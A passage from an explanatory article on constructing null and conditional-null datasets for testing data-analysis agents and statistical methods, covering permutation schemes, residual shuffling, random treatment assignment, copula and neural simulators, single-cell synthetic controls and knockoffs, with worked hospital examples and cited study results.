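| 28 | F | no drug | 0 | 116 | 133 |
| 79 | M | drug | 20 | 153 | 148 |

The agent sees only the second of the two blood-pressure columns. The shuffle removes every relation between blood pressure and the rest of the table, which makes this a full null, a dataset where the outcome is unrelated to everything else. It keeps all relations among the predictor and the covariates, along with the pattern of missing values in those columns. For example, the untreated patients all have a dose of zero again, and the oldest patients still get the drug.

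Before the shuffle, treated patients averaged 23 mmHg higher than untreated ones. Now they average 13 mmHg lower, and a careless agent could report that the drug works. Six of the 20 ways to choose which three of the six readings go to the treated patients produce a gap of at least 13 mmHg in either direction, so a gap this large would occur by chance 30% of the time.

The builder has to look for columns that depend on the outcome and shuffle them together with it, so that each row's values still match. If the hospital's table also had a column marking patients with high blood pressure, shuffling only the readings would make that column contradict them, and treated patients would still be marked as having high blood pressure more often.

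Even when the builder gets this right, the shuffled table is obviously odd because blood pressure no longer rises with age. *The impact of sex on blood pressure and anthropometry trajectories* reports that, among Nigerian adults, average systolic pressure was 115.9 mmHg in women aged 15 to 24 and 141.7 mmHg in women aged 55 to 64. *Age-Related Changes in Global Motion Coherence* found a correlation of 0.41 between age and systolic pressure in a sample of only 73 adults. In a shuffled table of 1,000 patients, the correlation will almost always be between −0.1 and 0.1. An agent that plots blood pressure against age therefore has good reason to doubt the data before it considers the drug.

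The lost relation with age also makes the test easier, because an agent that forgets to adjust for age no longer gets a biased answer. The dataset can catch an agent that runs too many tests or misreads a p-value, but not one that mistakes the effect of age for the effect of the drug.

Keeping the covariates intact preserves one trap that shuffling each column separately removes. If the shuffle happens to give the high readings to older patients, blood pressure will probably also be higher among treated patients and those on larger doses, because age, treatment and dose are correlated. An agent may think these three associations support one another when a single accident produced them all.

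Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, used an outcome-only shuffle to test JANUS, a method for auditing language models. JANUS looks for properties of questions that are associated with a higher or lower error rate. Each row of their tables is a question that a model has answered. The outcome is whether the answer was wrong, and the other columns, which they call descriptors, record yes-or-no properties of the question, such as whether it is long.

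JANUS itself shuffles individual descriptors instead and leaves the errors alone. It uses the resulting "decoys" to learn how large a difference can arise by chance and to set a threshold. Shuffling descriptors separately breaks the relations between them. For example, one of the tables has a column for questions that need a long chain of lookups, another for indirectly worded questions and a third for questions with both properties. If someone shuffled these columns separately, some questions would be marked as having both properties in the third column but neither property in the first two.

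To measure how often JANUS reports false patterns, Repantis and colleagues kept the descriptors fixed and shuffled only the errors. They shuffled separately within the half of the data used to find patterns and the half used to confirm them, so each half kept its total number of errors. They repeated this 50,000 times for each of three tables. For comparison, they applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction for multiple tests, to the same data.

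| Table | Any false pattern found, standard correction | Any false pattern found, JANUS | Any false pattern confirmed, standard correction | Any false pattern confirmed, JANUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled lookup task | 5.4% | 11.0% | 1.4% | 3.3% |
| MuSiQue | 6.6% | 9.9% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| LongBench v2 | 4.6% | 23.0% | 1.4% | 8.5% |

The 23% for LongBench v2, a public benchmark, comes largely from comparing 41 descriptors with only 100 decoys. Under JANUS's rule, a lone descriptor passes if no decoy shows a difference as large. If all 141 were independent draws from the same distribution, the largest would be a real descriptor 41/141 of the time, or 29%. Tied values and overlap between the descriptors make the true figure somewhat lower. When Repantis and colleagues used 1,000 decoys, the rate fell to 9.8%. They could measure this weakness only on data with no true effect.

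The 50,000 shuffles were feasible because JANUS is a fixed program and the model's answers were already saved. Testing a data-analysis agent requires another complete run for each new shuffle.

The number of rows can also overstate how much information a shuffled dataset holds. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) shuffles diagnoses while leaving the brain recordings in place, then retrains a classifier. It measures performance by AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random case of one diagnosis above a random case of the other, where 0.5 is guessing. In a task that shuffled labels within each person's recordings, the shuffled scores averaged 0.502 with a standard deviation of 0.010. In the tasks that reassigned diagnoses between whole participants, the standard deviation was between 0.068 and 0.114. With the real diagnoses, one classifier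 scored 0.670 at telling Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia, and about one shuffle in ten scored at least as high.

The same applies to a hospital table with several visits per patient. If a patient's treatment never changes between visits, the builder has to shuffle treatments between patients, and the n in 1/√(n − 1) is closer to the number of patients than to the number of visits. Shuffling blood pressure across all the visits would also remove the similarity between one patient's successive readings, and an agent could notice that it is missing.

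In the hospital's table, a builder can keep the rise of blood pressure with age by shuffling the treatment column instead, although the dose has to move with the treatment to avoid impossible rows. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) shuffles treatment in data from three studies, making 34 versions of each, and gives all 102 to a coding agent. One of the studies gets an invented treatment column, for a randomised intervention that never took place. In a randomised trial, shuffling treatment removes little besides any treatment effect, because treatment was unrelated to age from the start. In ordinary hospital records, where the drug goes mostly to older patients, a builder who wants to keep that pattern has to shuffle treatment only among patients of similar age.

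## How can one relationship be removed while the rest stay?

The hospital needs a table in which blood pressure still rises with age and the drug still goes mostly to older patients, but the drug has no effect. This is a conditional null. Once an analyst knows a patient's age and sex, learning whether the patient takes the drug does not help to predict blood pressure. With y for the outcome, x for the predictor and z for the covariates,

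P(y | x, z) = P(y | z).

Suppose half the patients are over 60 and have an average blood pressure of 145 mmHg, while the younger half average 125. Doctors prescribe a drug to 80% of the older patients and 20% of the younger ones, but the drug has no effect. The treated patients average 0.8 × 145 + 0.2 × 125 = 141 mmHg, and the untreated patients average 0.2 × 145 + 0.8 × 125 = 129. The drug appears to raise blood pressure by 12 mmHg, but the gap disappears when an analyst compares patients within each age group. In a table of 1,000 patients, an agent that doesn't adjust for age will report a false effect almost every time. In a full null, failing to adjust for age would not create this bias.

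The builder has to word the question carefully. The correct answer is no if the question is whether the drug changes blood pressure, but an agent asked only about an association should say yes, because treatment and blood pressure are associated in this table.

### Shuffling within groups

One way to build a conditional null is to group patients with the same covariate values and shuffle the treatment column within each group. A woman in her seventies can swap treatments only with other women in their seventies. Each group keeps its share of treated patients, so the drug still goes mostly to older patients. Each patient's recorded blood pressure also stays the same.

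Permutation tests rely on exchangeability, which means that reordering the values does not change their joint distribution. *Global quantile regression* (2023) describes six permutation strategies for one family of regression models and notes that only the strategy for categorical covariates, such as sex, meets this condition exactly. Age has to be cut into bands first. Wide bands keep the null true, because the new treatment column depends only on the band, which age determines, but they lose detail. If doctors treat 79-year-olds more often than 61-year-olds, a single band for everyone over 60 will remove that difference.

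Narrow bands cause a worse problem. Ten age bands, two sexes, four clinics and smoking status (yes or no) make 160 groups, or about six patients per group in a table of 1,000. Shuffling treatment within a group changes nothing if the group has only one patient or if all its patients had the same treatment, so those rows keep any real effect of the drug. In the six-patient table used earlier, the three patients over 60 all take the drug and the three younger ones do not, so shuffling within those two bands changes nobody's treatment. A builder should therefore count the groups that contain both treated and untreated patients, and widen the bands or drop rows if there are too few.

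### Shuffling what the covariates leave unexplained

The statisticians David Freedman and David Lane described a method in 1983 that needs no groups. According to *Covariate-adjusted Fisher randomization tests for the average treatment effect* (2020), they offered it as "an alternative interpretation of a reported significance level" and not as a formal test, but it has since become a standard one. The builder fits a regression of the outcome on the covariates, leaving the treatment out. This gives each patient i a predicted value ŷᵢ and a residual eᵢ = yᵢ − ŷᵢ, the part of the blood pressure that the covariates do not explain. The builder then shuffles the residuals and adds them back:

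y*ᵢ = ŷᵢ + e_π(i),

where π is a random reordering of the rows. Here are four invented patients, with age as the only covariate. The fitted line is 100 + 0.6 × age.

| Age | Treatment | Blood pressure | Predicted from age | Residual | Shuffled residual | New blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | no drug | 128 | 124 | +4 | −6 | 118 |
| 50 | drug | 124 | 130 | −6 | +2 | 132 |
| 60 | no drug | 136 | 136 | 0 | +4 | 140 |
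| 70 | drug | 144 | 142 | +2 | 0 | 142 |

Blood pressure still rises with age in the last column. In the original data, the treated patients were on average 2 mmHg below the line and the untreated ones 2 above it, which might have been a real effect. After the shuffle, the treated patients are on average 1 above the line and the untreated ones 1 below it, which is due to chance. Over all possible shuffles, the difference between the two groups averages zero.

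To use the method as a test, a statistician makes many such shuffles and counts how often the shuffled data give a result as strong as the original (Hemerik, 2026, *Multiple Testing*). A builder can stop after one shuffle and give the table to an agent. Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues (2014, *Permutation inference for the general linear model*) compared ten such methods in simulations and found Freedman and Lane's among the best at controlling false positives and detecting real effects. They call it approximate because estimated residuals do not behave exactly like the true errors. That affects the p-value of the original data, but it does not put an effect into the new table, because the builder made each new blood pressure from the covariates and a randomly chosen residual, so treatment could not influence it.

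The fit affects how realistic the new table looks. If blood pressure follows a curve with age, a straight-line fit leaves the curve in the residuals, and shuffling the residuals turns that curve into noise. The new table then follows a straight line, so an agent that makes the simplest adjustment for age is guaranteed to adjust correctly. A covariate left out of the fit stays related to the outcome only through its relationships with the columns in the fit. According to *An Empirical Comparison of Parametric and Permutation Tests for Regression Analysis* (2017), Freedman and Lane advised against the method when a covariate has extreme values or is closely correlated with the predictor, and suggested plotting the residuals against the covariate to check the fit.

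In a variant called sign-flipping, each residual stays with its own patient and a coin toss decides whether to reverse its sign. The 50-year-old in the table would get either 130 − 6 = 124 or 130 + 6 = 136. Winkler and colleagues explain that shuffling requires the errors to have the same distribution for everyone, while sign-flipping requires them to be independent and symmetric around zero. Flipping suits a table in which blood pressure varies more among old patients than young ones, because each patient's residual keeps its size. It suits hospital bills badly, because a patient whose bill was $90,000 above the prediction could end up with one $90,000 below it, which may be a negative amount.

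### Counts and yes/no outcomes

Residual shuffling often produces impossible values when the outcome is a count or a yes/no variable. Suppose the outcome is death within a year, coded 1 for death and 0 for survival. A 70-year-old with a predicted risk of 0.30 died, which leaves a residual of 0.70. If the shuffle gives that residual to a 40-year-old with a predicted risk of 0.05, the new outcome is 0.75, which is neither 0 nor 1. If the outcome is a count of clinic visits, a patient with 0.5 predicted visits who receives a residual of −2 ends up with −1.5 visits.

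*A permutation test for inference in logistic regression* (Potter, 2005) avoids this by leaving the outcome unchanged. The method regresses the predictor on the covariates and shuffles the predictor's residuals. Werft and Benner (2010) extend it to counts and other kinds of outcome in *glmperm*. A builder could use the same idea for a continuous predictor such as body weight by adding the shuffled residuals back to the predicted weights. For a yes/no treatment, this would produce impossible treatment values, such as 0.4. Shuffling within groups still works because it only rearranges existing values.

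Whether impossible values can safely be rounded depends on the effect being removed. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) studied null data for interactions, in which the effect of a combination differs from the sum of its parts' effects. Suppose someone with neither of two traits has an underlying score of 2.2 on a questionnaire item, and each trait adds 0.2. Someone with one trait then scores 2.4, and someone with both scores 2.6. Rounding turns the first two scores into 2 and the third into 3, which creates an interaction that was not in the underlying scores.

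This does not happen to the hospital's treatment effect. If the unrounded blood pressures are independent of treatment among patients with the same covariates, the rounded ones are too.

### Three generators that remove only interactions

Rahul and colleagues studied whether language models treat people with particular combinations of identities differently than the separate effects of those identities would predict. They had models rate 10,000 invented Indian personas on personality and mental health questionnaires. Each persona had six attributes, such as gender, religion and caste, and the researchers tested 738 pairs of attribute values. If a model rates women 3 points higher on anxiety and Muslims 4 points higher on depression, a Muslim woman who gets both increases shows no interaction. A null dataset for this question has to keep every attribute's separate effect.

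They built such data from the models' real answers with three generators. "Permute", Freedman and Lane's method, predicts each answer from all six attributes and shuffles the residuals across personas. "Flip" uses the same predictions but randomly reverses the signs of the residuals. "Group-mean" fits no regression. It starts from the overall average and, for each of the persona's six attribute values, adds the difference between that value's average and the overall average. It then adds what remains of the persona's real answer, with a random sign.

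The researchers included the group-mean generator because their own detection method fits the same regression as the other two generators, and they wanted a check that did not favour that method. Anyone building datasets to test agents has a similar reason to vary how the data are generated. Most agents will probably try a linear regression first, and null data made from a linear regression match its assumptions better than hospital records would.

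Rahul and colleagues tested their method on 500 null datasets for each of 22 combinations of model, scoring method and generator. The share of datasets with at least one false interaction ranged from 2.6% to 7.0%, against an intended 5%. An older criterion flags a combination when it lies further from the average than either of its parts. This criterion flagged 66.1 false interactions per dataset when the researchers judged it against fully shuffled data, but only 0.03 when they judged it against data that kept the separate effects.

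The full shuffle failed because it erased the separate effects along with the interactions. As a result, two ordinary effects that happened to add up looked highly unusual compared with the shuffled data.

### Adding a random treatment to real records

A builder can also leave the real records unchanged and add a column for an invented treatment, assigned to each patient by coin toss. Because the outcomes already existed, the assignment cannot have affected them. The other columns keep all their real structure, including curved relationships, missing values and repeated measurements, and the method works for any type of outcome. Lee and colleagues did this with heart patients in 1980.

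He and colleagues used it in the study of repeated analysis described earlier. They took outcomes from four real databases: the finishing positions of Formula 1 drivers, the click-through rates of online advertisements, the value of purchases and reviews that Amazon products received, and the number of ratings that users gave on a beer-review site. For each database, they randomly assigned a treatment with no effect 60 times, which gave 240 experiments for each of eleven language models. In the prompt, they told the model that the product team believed the treatment worked and wanted to know whether the effect was significant.

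In each round, the model wrote a short program that chose which parts of each unit's history to adjust for, such as the number of ratings in the previous 90 days. He and colleagues compared three ways of reaching a final result:

| Procedure | False positives, all models | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Search all the data for ten rounds, then choose which analysis to report | 11.1% | 9.6–12.5% |
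| Fix each batch's analysis before seeing its outcomes ("lock before reveal") | 6.8% | 5.4–7.9% |
| Report the first analysis, chosen before seeing any results | 7.5% | not reported |

Under the lock-before-reveal rule, the final estimate combined ten batches of data. The model could learn from earlier batches but could not go back and choose a more favourable analysis for them. When He and colleagues reran the programs written under this rule on the complete data and reported the most significant result, false positives rose again to between 8.8% and 12.1%. The programs were the same, so the increase came from choosing among the results.

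The first analysis involved no search, so its 7.5% is a fairer baseline than 5%. About 3.6 percentage points of the 11.1% are therefore due to the search. A free-running agent might do worse, because it can also pick another outcome, drop inconvenient rows or look at subgroups, while these models could change only the covariate adjustment.

Random assignment also makes the task easier, because it removes confounding, in which a third variable such as age influences both who gets the treatment and the outcome. The prompt told the models that adjustment could not bias the estimate. A builder can restore confounding by making the probability of treatment depend on age, for example by giving the drug to patients over 60 with 80% probability and to the rest with 20%. The drug still has no effect, but an agent that ignores age will appear to find one. The probabilities can depend on any recorded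 column, so the builder can copy the real hospital's prescribing pattern.

### Patients with several visits, clinics and time series

All these methods need adapting when rows depend on one another, as one patient's successive readings do. Shuffling the residuals of individual visits would erase that dependence, just as shuffling the readings themselves does.

Winkler and colleagues describe two remedies. When the rows within a block depend on one another equally, a builder can shuffle within the block. When the comparison is between blocks, as with a drug that each patient takes either throughout or never, the builder has to move each block as a unit and keep its rows in order. Blocks can change places only if they are the same size, which real records often are not. *Permutation tests for assessing potential non-linear associations between treatment use* (2023) notes that a patient with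 a full set of measurements might otherwise receive the residuals of someone with fewer. It deals with this by first transforming the residuals to remove the correlation within each patient. A simpler solution is to exchange residuals only between patients with the same number of visits.

Data from families need similar care because relatives resemble one another. *Fast and powerful genome wide association of dense genetic data* states that permutation tests that ignore relatedness lead to invalid conclusions.

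If whole clinics adopt a drug, the builder has to assign the invented treatment to whole clinics. With ten clinics and five of them treated, there are only 252 possible assignments, however many patients each clinic has. An agent that counts 1,000 patients as 1,000 independent observations may mistake an ordinary difference between clinics for an effect of the drug. If the builder randomised individual patients instead, the test would no longer catch this common mistake.

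In a time series, neighbouring values resemble each other. Suppose an agent has ten years of daily hospital admissions and air pollution readings. Shuffling the pollution readings across days would destroy their day-to-day pattern and their seasons. A builder could instead swap whole months between years, so that January 2021 gets the pollution readings of January 2023. Each month keeps its internal pattern and its season, though the readings may jump where two months meet.

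### When an association is real but the effect is not

A conditional null can be much harder for an agent than a table of noise, because it may contain a strong association that the agent has to explain. *CONFIRM* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well automated systems handle this in brain imaging. Its benchmark, NeuroClaimBench, contains 489 claims, such as that the hippocampus is smaller in people with Alzheimer's disease. Each claim comes with a fixed analysis plan and data. Of these claims, 150 are "designed controls", which have a deliberate flaw that should stop anyone from reporting the finding.

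| Type of control | Number | Deliberate flaw | Is the effect certainly absent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-label | 42 | Randomly shuffled diagnoses | Yes |
| Site-confounded | 42 | Groups drawn in unequal proportions from different scanning sites | No |
| Broad-search | 42 | A significant result picked from many tests, with no correction | No |
| Underpowered | 21 | Too few participants to detect a modest effect reliably | No |
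| Nonreplicating | 3 | A result that fails to reappear in a second group of participants | No |

Only the random-label controls are null datasets in the sense used here. In the others, the analysis does not justify its conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true. For example, the underpowered controls have less than an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between groups. Reaching 80% takes about 175 people per group. A study with 40 per group would fall short, yet it could correctly detect the much larger brain shrinkage that Alzheimer's disease causes. A real effect can also fail to replicate if the second sample is small. Counting every accepted control as a false positive would therefore mix false findings with true ones that rest on poor evidence.

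In the site-confounded controls, a difference between scanners can look like a difference between groups of people. If most of the patients were scanned at one hospital and most of the healthy volunteers at another, and the first hospital's scanner makes the hippocampus look slightly smaller, the patients will appear to have lost brain tissue whether or not they have. An analysis can separate the scanner's effect from real tissue loss only if it accounts for the site.

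In CONFIRM, Wei and colleagues' own system, a language model writes an analysis plan, ordinary code runs it, and fixed rules decide whether the system may report the result. Its three settings, Screen, Replicate and Full, apply increasingly strict rules. The researchers compared it with a simple significance filter, a fixed rule from an earlier system called VERITAS, a single judge based on GPT-5.5 and a panel of three GPT-5.5 reviewers. All received the same evidence about each finished analysis, including how strongly site was associated with group. The table also shows how many of 31 claims supported by published research each method accepted.

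| Method | Designed controls accepted | Supported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| VERITAS rule | 38% | 65% |
| Single GPT-5.5 judge | 29% | 55% |
| Significance filter | 28% | 52% |
| Panel of three GPT-5.5 reviewers | 23% | 48% |
| CONFIRM-Screen | 3% | 61% |
| CONFIRM-Replicate | 1% | 48% |
| CONFIRM-Full | 0% | 48% |

Nearly all the language models' failures came from confounding. The four comparison methods accepted between 79% and 100% of the site-confounded controls. The percentages imply that the single judge, the panel and the significance filter each accepted only one or two of the other 108 controls. They rejected almost all the shuffled diagnoses, so a test made only of true nulls like these would have made all three look nearly perfect. The two methods based on GPT-5.5 had the information they needed, that site differed between the groups, but accepted the finding anyway.

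CONFIRM's own score is less surprising because its rules match the flaws in the controls. One rule rejects any claim whose analysis leaves out a recorded site, scanner or software variable that differs between the groups, and the site-confounded controls leave out site by design. When Wei and colleagues removed this rule, the share of controls that CONFIRM-Full accepted rose by 24 percentage points, though rules of this kind cannot catch unrecorded confounders.

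NeuroClaimBench tests judgement of finished analyses, whereas a data-analysis agent has to find the problem in the raw table. To create confounding while knowing that the true effect is zero, a builder can use the weighted coin to assign an invented drug to patients in the hospital's records, with the odds depending on clinic instead of age. If one clinic's patients have higher blood pressure and most of the patients assigned the drug are from that clinic, treated patients will have higher blood pressure even though the drug does nothing. An agent that adjusts for clinic should find no effect.

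If the builder then deletes the clinic column, the drug still has no effect, but the agent may be unable to discover this. A sound regression on the remaining columns can give a large and highly significant difference between treated and untreated patients, so it would be unfair to mark an agent wrong for reporting that difference. The builder can still mark it wrong for saying that the drug caused the difference. A good answer would report the association and explain that the treated patients may differ from the others in ways the table does not record.

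## How can a simulator produce null data that keep real correlations?

A simulator estimates how the columns behave and draws new, fictional patients, while shuffling and random assignment reuse most of the hospital's records. This helps when a language model may have read a public dataset during training, because it can't recall rows that didn't exist then. A simulator can also produce any number of tables of any size, whereas repeated shuffles of one table of 1,000 patients always contain the same 1,000 ages. And a hospital that can't release its records may be able to release simulated ones.

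Simulation doesn't guarantee privacy, however. Kapar, Koenen and Jullum (2025) point out in *What's Wrong with Your Synthetic Tabular Data?* that a generator that returned an exact copy of the original data would get perfect scores for resemblance and diversity. The builder therefore has to check that the new rows don't duplicate real ones. Simulation also loses some realism, because a simulated table contains only the patterns its model captured.

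### The Gaussian copula

A copula describes how columns vary together, separately from how each column is distributed. The Gaussian copula does this with one correlation for each pair of columns. The example below applies it to five invented patients.

| Age | Rank | Normal score | Blood pressure | Rank | Normal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 1 | −0.97 | 121 | 1 | −0.97 |
| 45 | 2 | −0.43 | 138 | 3 | 0 |
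| 52 | 3 | 0 | 133 | 2 | −0.43 |
| 66 | 4 | 0.43 | 139 | 4 | 0.43 |
| 71 | 5 | 0.97 | 148 | 5 | 0.97 |

The builder ranks each column and divides each rank by 6, one more than the number of patients. The lowest rank becomes 1/6, and its normal score is −0.97, the point on a standard normal curve with 1/6 of the area to its left. The two columns of scores have a correlation of 0.92. With more columns, the builder calculates a matrix of these correlations.

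To create a patient, the simulator draws two independent values from a normal distribution, say 0.60 and −0.50. It uses the first as the age score and combines the two to get a blood pressure score with the right correlation:

0.92 × 0.60 + √(1 − 0.92²) × (−0.50) = 0.36.

About 73% of a normal curve lies below a score of 0.60. In the sorted list of ages, that position falls between 66 and 71, at about 68. A score of 0.36 corresponds to 64%, which gives a blood pressure of about 139. The new patient is 68 years old with a reading of 139, a combination nobody in the original table has.

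Each column keeps its own distribution, so hospital bills stay skewed and blood pressures stay plausible. But a single correlation can't describe a relationship that changes direction. If very thin and very heavy patients both have a high risk of death, the correlation between weight and death may be close to zero, and the simulated table will lose the pattern. The copula also misses patterns that involve three columns, such as a link between weight and blood pressure that exists only in men. Columns such as clinic have no natural order to rank, so a builder might fit a separate copula for each clinic.

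### Setting the wrong correlation to zero

For a full null, the builder sets every correlation between the outcome and the other columns to zero. A conditional null needs more care. Suppose every patient takes the drug and the question is whether a larger dose changes blood pressure. Dose has a 0.5 correlation with age, and age has a 0.4 correlation with blood pressure. Setting the correlation between dose and blood pressure to zero would then create an effect.

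The partial correlation measures how dose (x) and blood pressure (y) are related once an analyst accounts for age (z):

(r_xy − r_xz r_zy) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_zy²)) = (0 − 0.5 × 0.4) / √(0.75 × 0.84) = −0.25.

Older patients take larger doses and have higher blood pressure, so patients on larger doses should have higher blood pressure too. If the simulated data don't show this, then among patients of the same age, larger doses must go with lower blood pressure. When blood pressure has a standard deviation of 20 mmHg, a dose one standard deviation larger goes with a reading about 5 mmHg lower, which is about eight standard errors from zero in a table of 1,000 patients. An agent that correctly adjusts for age will lose marks for reporting this association, while one that forgets to adjust will find nothing and get full marks.

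The correct value is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, which makes the partial correlation zero. With several covariates, the builder needs

r_xy = r_xzᵀ R_zz⁻¹ r_zy,

where R_zz is the matrix of correlations among the covariates, and r_xz and r_zy list their correlations with the predictor and the outcome. Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Panning for Gold*, define a null variable in the same conditional way.

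Even a correlation of 0.2 between dose and blood pressure is wrong if the table records age only roughly. Suppose the simulator draws an exact age for each patient, but the table shows only whether the patient is older or younger than the median. Within each half, the older patients still tend to take larger doses and have higher blood pressure, which leaves a correlation of about 0.08 between the two. In a table of 1,000 patients, an agent that adjusts for the recorded age group will get a significant result about three times in four. To avoid this, the builder can finish the covariates first, including any rounding, and then generate the outcome from the values the agent will see.

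### One column at a time

Column-by-column synthesis with decision trees generates each column from the earlier ones. The simulator first draws ages at random from the real data, then generates sex from age, then treatment from age and sex, and so on. For each later column, a decision tree sorts the real patients into groups, called leaves, using yes/no questions about the earlier columns. For example, one leaf in the tree for blood pressure might hold five women over 60, with readings of 138, 144, 147, 151 and 155. When the simulator creates a 67-year-old woman who belongs in that leaf, it picks one of those five readings at random.

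Trees can capture curved relationships and differences between subgroups that a copula misses, and they produce only values that occur in the original column. However, large leaves blur the relationship with age, while a leaf with only two patients may reproduce recognisable records. According to Kapar and colleagues, tree-based generators have matched or beaten neural networks on tabular data with much less computation, although recent networks have narrowed the gap.

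To impose the conditional null, the builder leaves treatment out of the tree for blood pressure. The builder must also leave out anything the drug may have changed, such as heart rate after treatment. Otherwise, treatment will still affect blood pressure through heart rate in the new table. The builder can keep heart rate in the table by generating it without using treatment as an input.

Missing values need their own columns. For blood pressure, the builder can add a yes/no column that marks missing readings, simulate it like any other column, and then delete the marked readings. The marks should not depend on both treatment and blood pressure. If high readings were deleted more often for treated patients than for untreated ones, the remaining readings in the treated group would be lower on average, and the drug would appear to work.

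### Neural networks and language models

Neural generators learn all the columns together. *Modeling Tabular data using Conditional GAN* (2019) introduced the two best-known examples, CTGAN and TVAE. CTGAN trains two networks against each other. One turns random numbers into rows, and the other estimates whether a row is real or generated. As the second network improves, the first has to produce more convincing rows. TVAE learns to compress each row into a short code and rebuild the row from it, then creates new rows from random codes.

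Rare categories are hard for such models to learn because they provide few training examples. *A Comparative Study of Open-Source Libraries for Synthetic Tabular Data Generation* (2025) explains that CTGAN addresses this by repeatedly picking a category during training and learning what the other columns look like for rows in that category. It picks categories according to the logarithm of their frequency, so a clinic with 10 of the hospital's 1,000 patients would come up about a quarter of the time in that column, rather than 1% of the time.

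Diffusion models such as TabDDPM add random noise to real rows and train a network to remove it. The trained network can then turn pure noise into a new row. Language-model generators treat each row as text and learn to generate similar rows. One of them, GReaT, starts from a large pretrained language model, as *TabularFM* (2024) describes. This is a drawback for testing data-analysis agents, because that model may already have been trained on the public dataset and could reproduce parts of it.

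Kapar and colleagues examined synthetic data that TabSyn, a recent diffusion model, generated from a public table of 47,876 people with columns such as age, education, occupation and hours worked. The real table codes education as a whole number, but TabSyn also produced fractions. It generated too few people in protective services, a rare occupation. One of its synthetic people was a 17-year-old who had left school after the seventh or eighth grade, as had only 0.7% of the real 17-year-olds. The researchers removed every row with a missing value before training, so TabSyn could not learn where values tend to be missing. A later section covers whether an agent would notice such flaws.

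Exact rules between columns are also hard to preserve. A bill's total must equal the sum of its parts, and a patient's postcode determines the city. *Preserving logical and functional dependencies in synthetic tabular data* (2024) compares how well generators, including CTGAN, TVAE and TabDDPM, preserve such relationships. A model that learns only approximate patterns may produce charges of $400 and $250 with a total of $662. The builder can avoid this by simulating the charges and adding them to get the total, and by looking up the city from the postcode.

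Imposing the null is harder, because a neural generator learns the drug's effect along with everything else and has no single setting that removes it. Training the generator on a shuffled table does not solve this. A shuffled table of 400 patients can easily have a chance correlation of 0.05 between treatment and blood pressure, and the generator may learn it as a real pattern. If the builder then draws 100,000 patients, that correlation will be about 16 standard errors from zero. A copula has the same weakness if the builder estimates the null correlation from shuffled data instead of calculating it. It is safer to let the neural generator produce only the covariates and the predictor, and to draw the outcome from a separate model that never uses the predictor.

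### Synthetic null data in single-cell biology

Biologists already use simulated null data to test their own analyses. They measure the activity of thousands of genes in individual cells and record the counts in a table with a row for each cell and a column for each gene. An algorithm then sorts the cells into clusters, and the researchers test which genes differ between clusters to identify cell types. Using the same data for both steps is a mistake known as double dipping. Even if all the cells are of one type, the algorithm can split them into two groups, and the genes that determined the split will differ between the groups, just as height will differ significantly if patients are divided into a taller and a shorter half.

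*scDesign3 generates realistic in silico data for multimodal single-cell and spatial omics* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulator that can supply the missing control. scDesign3 fits a distribution to each gene's counts, with separate terms for cell type, experimental condition and batch, and then uses a copula to model the correlations between genes. Many cells have the same count for a gene, so scDesign3 breaks the ties with random numbers before calculating normal scores.

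Each term in the fitted model has a known meaning, so a user can set the effect of an experimental condition to zero and simulate new cells. In one real dataset, stimulation increased the activity of the gene IFI6 in two types of immune cell. Song and colleagues changed the fitted model to simulate cells in which stimulation affected both types, only one, or neither. They note that simulators based on deep learning are hard to alter in this way. Someone building a hospital dataset could do the same by modeling blood pressure from age, sex and treatment, then setting the treatment term to zero.

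ClusterDE uses scDesign3 to deal with double dipping. Song, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic control removes spurious discoveries from double dipping*, fit the simulator to the real cells as if they all belonged to one type. They draw the same number of synthetic cells, then run the same clustering and tests on both tables. Each gene gets a contrast score:

C = −log₁₀(p in the real data) − [−log₁₀(p in the synthetic data)].

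A gene that differs only because the algorithm split the cells should look about equally significant in both tables, so its score will be near zero. ClusterDE reports only genes with large positive scores. It chooses the cutoff to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported genes that are false positives.

To test ClusterDE, Song and colleagues simulated 200 datasets that each contained a single cell type, so every reported gene was a false positive. They set the target false discovery rate to 5% and tried five statistical tests. Seurat, a widely used program that uses the same data to form clusters and to test for differences between them, had a false discovery rate of 100% with all five. ClusterDE stayed below 5% with three of the tests but reached 16% and 28% with the other two, probably because the data did not fit those tests' assumptions.

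Two earlier methods designed to fix double dipping, Countsplit and the TN test, also failed. Their developers had checked them on simulated data in which the genes were independent. When Song and colleagues kept the correlations between genes, both methods produced p-values that were too small. Countsplit's false discovery rate was 68% with one test and 100% with another. A builder who tests agents on independent columns of noise could be misled in the same way.

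The results on real data were similar. Song and colleagues analysed five cell lines, each a population of one type of cell grown in a laboratory. ClusterDE reported no genes in 22 of the 25 combinations of cell line and test, while the other methods reported thousands, often more than half of all the genes. In four datasets that did contain two real subtypes of immune cell, ClusterDE reported between 55 and 173 genes with its default test, and it usually ranked a well-known marker of one subtype among the top ten.

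Song and colleagues also tried generating the synthetic cells by shuffling each gene separately and by running scDesign3 without its copula. Both methods lost the correlations between genes. The full simulator gave the most reliable control of false discoveries and the best detection of real differences.

The synthetic data are null only for the question of whether the cells form separate types. The cells' genes remain correlated, so an agent that reported a relationship between two genes would be right.

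### Knockoffs

Song and colleagues' comparison also included model-X knockoffs, an older construction that Candès and colleagues developed for choosing among many possible predictors. It gives every predictor an artificial twin, called a knockoff. Swapping any set of predictors with their twins must leave the joint distribution of all these columns unchanged, and the method creates the twins without looking at the outcome. An analyst then fits one model to the originals and the twins together and subtracts each twin's importance from its original's. For a predictor with no effect, the difference W is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the number of large negative differences indicates how many large positive ones are false. To keep the false discovery rate at or below q, the analyst selects every predictor with W ≥ t, where t is the smallest threshold that satisfies

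(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q.

The guarantee holds for any sample size and any relationship between the predictors and the outcome, provided the analyst knows the joint distribution of the predictors. Candès and colleagues had to estimate that distribution in a study of Crohn's disease, where the method made twice as many discoveries as the original analysis. On Song and colleagues' cell data, it controlled false discoveries but detected none of the real differences.

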